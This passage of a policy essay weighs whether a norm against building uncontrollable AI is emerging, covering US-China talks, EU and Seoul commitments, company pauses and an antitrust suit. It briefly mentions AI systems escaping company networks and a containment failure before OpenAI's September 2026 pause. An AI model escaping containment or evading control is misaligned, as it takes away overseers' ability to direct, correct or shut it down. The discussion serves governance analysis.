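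Governments adopted a similar rule for nuclear power within five months of the Chernobyl accident, in the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The Soviet Union had not disclosed the accident until Sweden detected the radiation. A country that hides a nuclear accident can expect its neighbours to find out, but an AI system that escapes inside an American or Chinese company's network may leave no sign abroad. To report the escape, a government would have to embarrass itself voluntarily and perhaps reveal how capable its best systems were.

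The negotiators have also made the vocabulary less clear. According to the White House, the two countries agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, which is Trump's preferred term. The Chinese side seems less attached to it, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a dialogue on "artificial intelligence". If American officials use "super intelligence" for every kind of AI, a call to prohibit superintelligence will sound like a call to prohibit chatbots and medical software. Campaigners chose the word because it seemed to distinguish dangerous systems from the rest. They may need another word, or to return to plainer language about machines that nobody can switch off.

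### Whether the critical states want limits

Trump's statements about AI varied in the autumn of 2026. In September he called fears that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In October he created an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On the day he met Xi, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

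Trump's four remarks do not establish a trend, because he often changes his mind. His officials have been more consistent. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. A year later he welcomed the talks with China but warned that they must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports. Three days before the Shenzhen summit the administration tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The administration is willing to manage accidents with China, but it has not said that there is anything the United States itself should refrain from building.

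China's public position is much closer to what campaigners want. Xi called for shared rules at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, and in Shenzhen he called for human control of AI. In September, according to Xinhua's Japanese service, a foreign ministry spokesman said that the UN should be central to governing AI and that China was ready to keep talking to the Americans. The second version of China's official *AI Safety Governance Framework*, from September 2025, added preventing loss of control to its principles.

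But China gives up little by making these statements while it is behind in AI. The Soviet Union also wanted to ban the weapons in which its rival was stronger. China's spending and industrial plans are better evidence of its aims, and they suggest that its government cares most about spreading AI through the economy. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI by 2027 and 2030, but none for superintelligence.

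Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that human-level AI was only a beginning and the ultimate goal was superintelligence. DeepSeek has long said that it aims to build human-level AI. A Chinese race could therefore start inside companies, as the American one did, without a decision by the government.

Bessent said in November that Chinese orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that China is allowed to buy, had been scarce because China was trying to build up its own chip industry. A government that expected superintelligence to be decisive within two or three years would probably buy every foreign chip it could get, so China's behaviour fits a plan for the next decade better. However, Bessent had a motive to play down Chinese progress, and Chinese companies had been renting foreign chips in data centres abroad until the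 US government restricted that as well.

China may also be unable to race, even if it wants to. In November, Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had only about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one. So the evidence supports Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing now. It is weaker evidence of what China would do if it caught up, and a norm would have to hold then too.

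### Other governments and the United Nations

Campaigners also need support from governments other than the two critical ones. By December 2025, more than 100 British members of parliament and peers had backed ControlAI's campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, but their support does not commit the British government.

Governments retreated from their earlier warnings about losing control of AI. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which both the United States and China signed, warned of "unintended issues of control" in the most advanced AI. Two summits later, in Paris in February 2025, about sixty countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that contained little about losing control. The United States and Britain refused to sign it.

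The European Union has come closest to writing a rule against building uncontrollable AI. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, lists loss of control among four risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess. It defines this as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Companies that sign promise to keep developing a model only if they judge such risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

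That promise covers development and defines the danger almost as the campaigners do. Its weakness is that each company sets its own standard of acceptable risk. The code also helps implement European law, so a company may follow it to avoid trouble with regulators. Still, critics inside and outside these companies can quote the promise.

The UN has adopted nothing as specific. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on AI without a vote. It calls on states and companies to refrain from using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. An uncontrollable system would presumably pose such risks, but that call covers using systems, not building them. The resolution also binds nobody, and its drafters were thinking more about discrimination and surveillance. In August 2025 the Assembly created a panel of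 forty scientists and an annual dialogue among governments, both limited to civilian AI. UN talks that produced no agreement still helped antinuclear campaigners, and the new dialogue could be as useful if some government raised loss of control every year.

### Why companies have to hold the norm

Nuclear restraint depended on perhaps a few dozen presidents, ministers and generals, because only they could order an attack. Companies, however, can train AI models without a government order. American companies need no federal licence to do so. Chinese companies must register chatbots and similar services, but only before offering them to the public, which is too late to stop a system that escapes from the laboratory. A state could therefore sincerely endorse the norm and learn from news reports that one of its companies had broken it.

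Governments can change that with laws and inspectors. Until they do, an unwritten norm works only if the people who approve training runs believe in it themselves. These people face different pressures than a president does. Investors can replace a chief executive who gives up a lead, and if a company stops, its employees and ideas may move to a competitor and the work may continue there. But AI companies also depend on a few thousand researchers who are hard to replace. Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some thought training should stop. If enough researchers refused to work on a project, the company would struggle to continue it, even if investors wanted it to.

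Companies have already more or less promised not to build uncontrollable AI. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Each agreed to define what level of risk was intolerable, and committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below that level. This states the norm clearly, but each company judges its own compliance, as with the European code.

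AI companies have a poor record of keeping promises of restraint. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. OpenAI has since spent years competing hard with Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded because they cared about safety. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons and dropped the promise in February 2025.

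The most important development was Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to give up its commitments to pause unilaterally. Since 2023, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* had committed it to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models' abilities. Sceptics predict this kind of reversal, since a promise to stop alone becomes harder to keep as competitors get closer. It is also a bad sign in Finnemore and Sikkink's terms. A norm survives when a company breaks it and apologises, but withdrawing the promise in advance tells everyone to stop expecting the company to comply.

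### How much the pauses cost

Later in the year both companies did pause, without a promise obliging them to.

| Company and date | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluating its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining its next model | At least six weeks, to January |
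| Anthropic, November 2026 | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve |

OpenAI's September pause followed a containment failure. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. He wanted time to improve security and alignment (making a system's aims match what its makers intend). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to do research on more capable ones.

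These measures probably do little to reduce the danger. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue in the meantime, as does everyone else's work. The pause on releases could cost Anthropic much more in sales than the training delay, but a company can keep improving a model it does not sell. Anthropic would better support a norm against building uncontrollable AI by selling the models it has and training no stronger ones.

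A small effect does not show that a company is insincere. Restraint is evidence of conviction when it costs a company more than the resulting goodwill is worth, because a company that cared only about its image would not do it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pause earns a company $300 million worth of goodwill from customers, regulators and future investors. If the pause costs $200 million, a cynical company will pause too, so outsiders cannot infer its motives. If it costs $500 million, a company will pause only if it values the added safety at more than $200 million.

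Anthropic's delay is hard to classify by this test. It began three weeks after the company released a new flagship model, so customers had no reason to be impatient. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, when a reputation for responsibility is unusually valuable. But investors also pay for growth, so telling them that the next model will be late may not raise the share price.

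Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is stronger evidence of conviction, although it was about how AI is used rather than what companies build. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk, and an appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026. Anthropic could have avoided the designation by giving way. No AI company has yet accepted a comparable penalty for refusing to train a model.

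There are easier ways to test a company's conviction. If it is holding back on principle, it should be willing to say beforehand what would make it stop and to let outsiders decide whether that condition has been met. It should also behave the same way when a competitor gets ahead. Altman and Brockman wrote in November that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of it. That is the language of appropriateness, since it rules the option out instead of weighing its consequences. But the proposal in which they made this promise called for limits that evolve, and it named nobody to check compliance.

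### The lawsuit over slowing down

American companies that agree to restrain one another also risk breaking antitrust law. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

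Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements to restrain trade, but companies don't violate it merely by doing the same thing at the same time. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a case based on parallel conduct because the plaintiffs had not offered facts suggesting an agreement. Companies that each slow down because they think going faster would be wrong should therefore be fairly safe from antitrust liability, which gives an unwritten norm an advantage over a written pact.

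An agreement among AI companies to slow down for humanity's sake would be risky under US antitrust law, even if it saved lives. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had forbidden engineers to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering produces dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that a belief that competition itself is harmful cannot justify restraining it. The AI companies would be making a similar argument, though about a much larger danger.

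In an assurance game, companies need to hear one another promise restraint, but the clearer those promises are, the more they look to a plaintiff's lawyer like an agreement. A company's lawyers would delete "We will wait if you will," although that is the kind of promise companies need in an assurance game. The safest approach legally is for each company to announce its own restraint without mentioning its rivals, but this is also the least reassuring to them.

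The government could remove the difficulty by passing a law that limits training, which would bind every American company without requiring them to agree with one another. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance might be enough to let companies share safety findings. American antitrust law also does not stop the US government from negotiating with China. Even if the lawsuit fails, it may have made executives more careful about their public statements, which are part of how a norm grows.

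### Two readings of the same events

An optimist can point to how quickly things moved. Eight years after Hiroshima, Dulles was trying to remove the nuclear taboo. Four years after ChatGPT appeared, the American and Chinese presidents had both said they wanted guardrails, and their governments had agreed in principle to warn each other about accidents. Two leading companies interrupted valuable work within a few months of their first serious incidents. Nobody in a comparable position defended the right to build a machine that people cannot control. Companies that go beyond what others think is safe now explain why, and critics judge them by their own statements.

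A sceptic would say that nobody gave up anything important that year. The pauses lasted days or weeks, and the companies that declared them decided when to end them. The one commitment that might have stopped a leading company for longer was dropped in February, before it could require a major sacrifice. The US government tightened its chip controls in the same week that it agreed on guardrails. Every developer says its own systems will be controllable, which easily explains why nobody defends uncontrollable AI.

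Sceptics have the stronger case about a norm against building uncontrollable AI. The campaigners for it are numerous and distinguished, but neither critical state has endorsed a prohibition, and no developer has abandoned a system it wanted on the grounds that nobody could show it would stay under control. The norm is still in the first stage of the norm life cycle. Optimists have a stronger case for two weaker norms, that companies should contain their systems and disclose escapes, and that people should keep making the important decisions. Governments and companies already act as though they owe others an explanation when they fall short of these two norms.

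The weaker norms might grow into the stronger one. Someone who accepts that a company must contain its systems can be asked why it should be allowed to train one it does not know how to contain. But the weaker norms might also replace the stronger one, if companies come to feel that disclosing every escape and keeping a person in charge of every decision is all that anyone could reasonably expect of them. Two events will soon provide a little more evidence. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where their officials could say what counts as an incident. Anthropic's training run is due to begin in January, and Amodei can either show what six weeks of work achieved or extend the delay.
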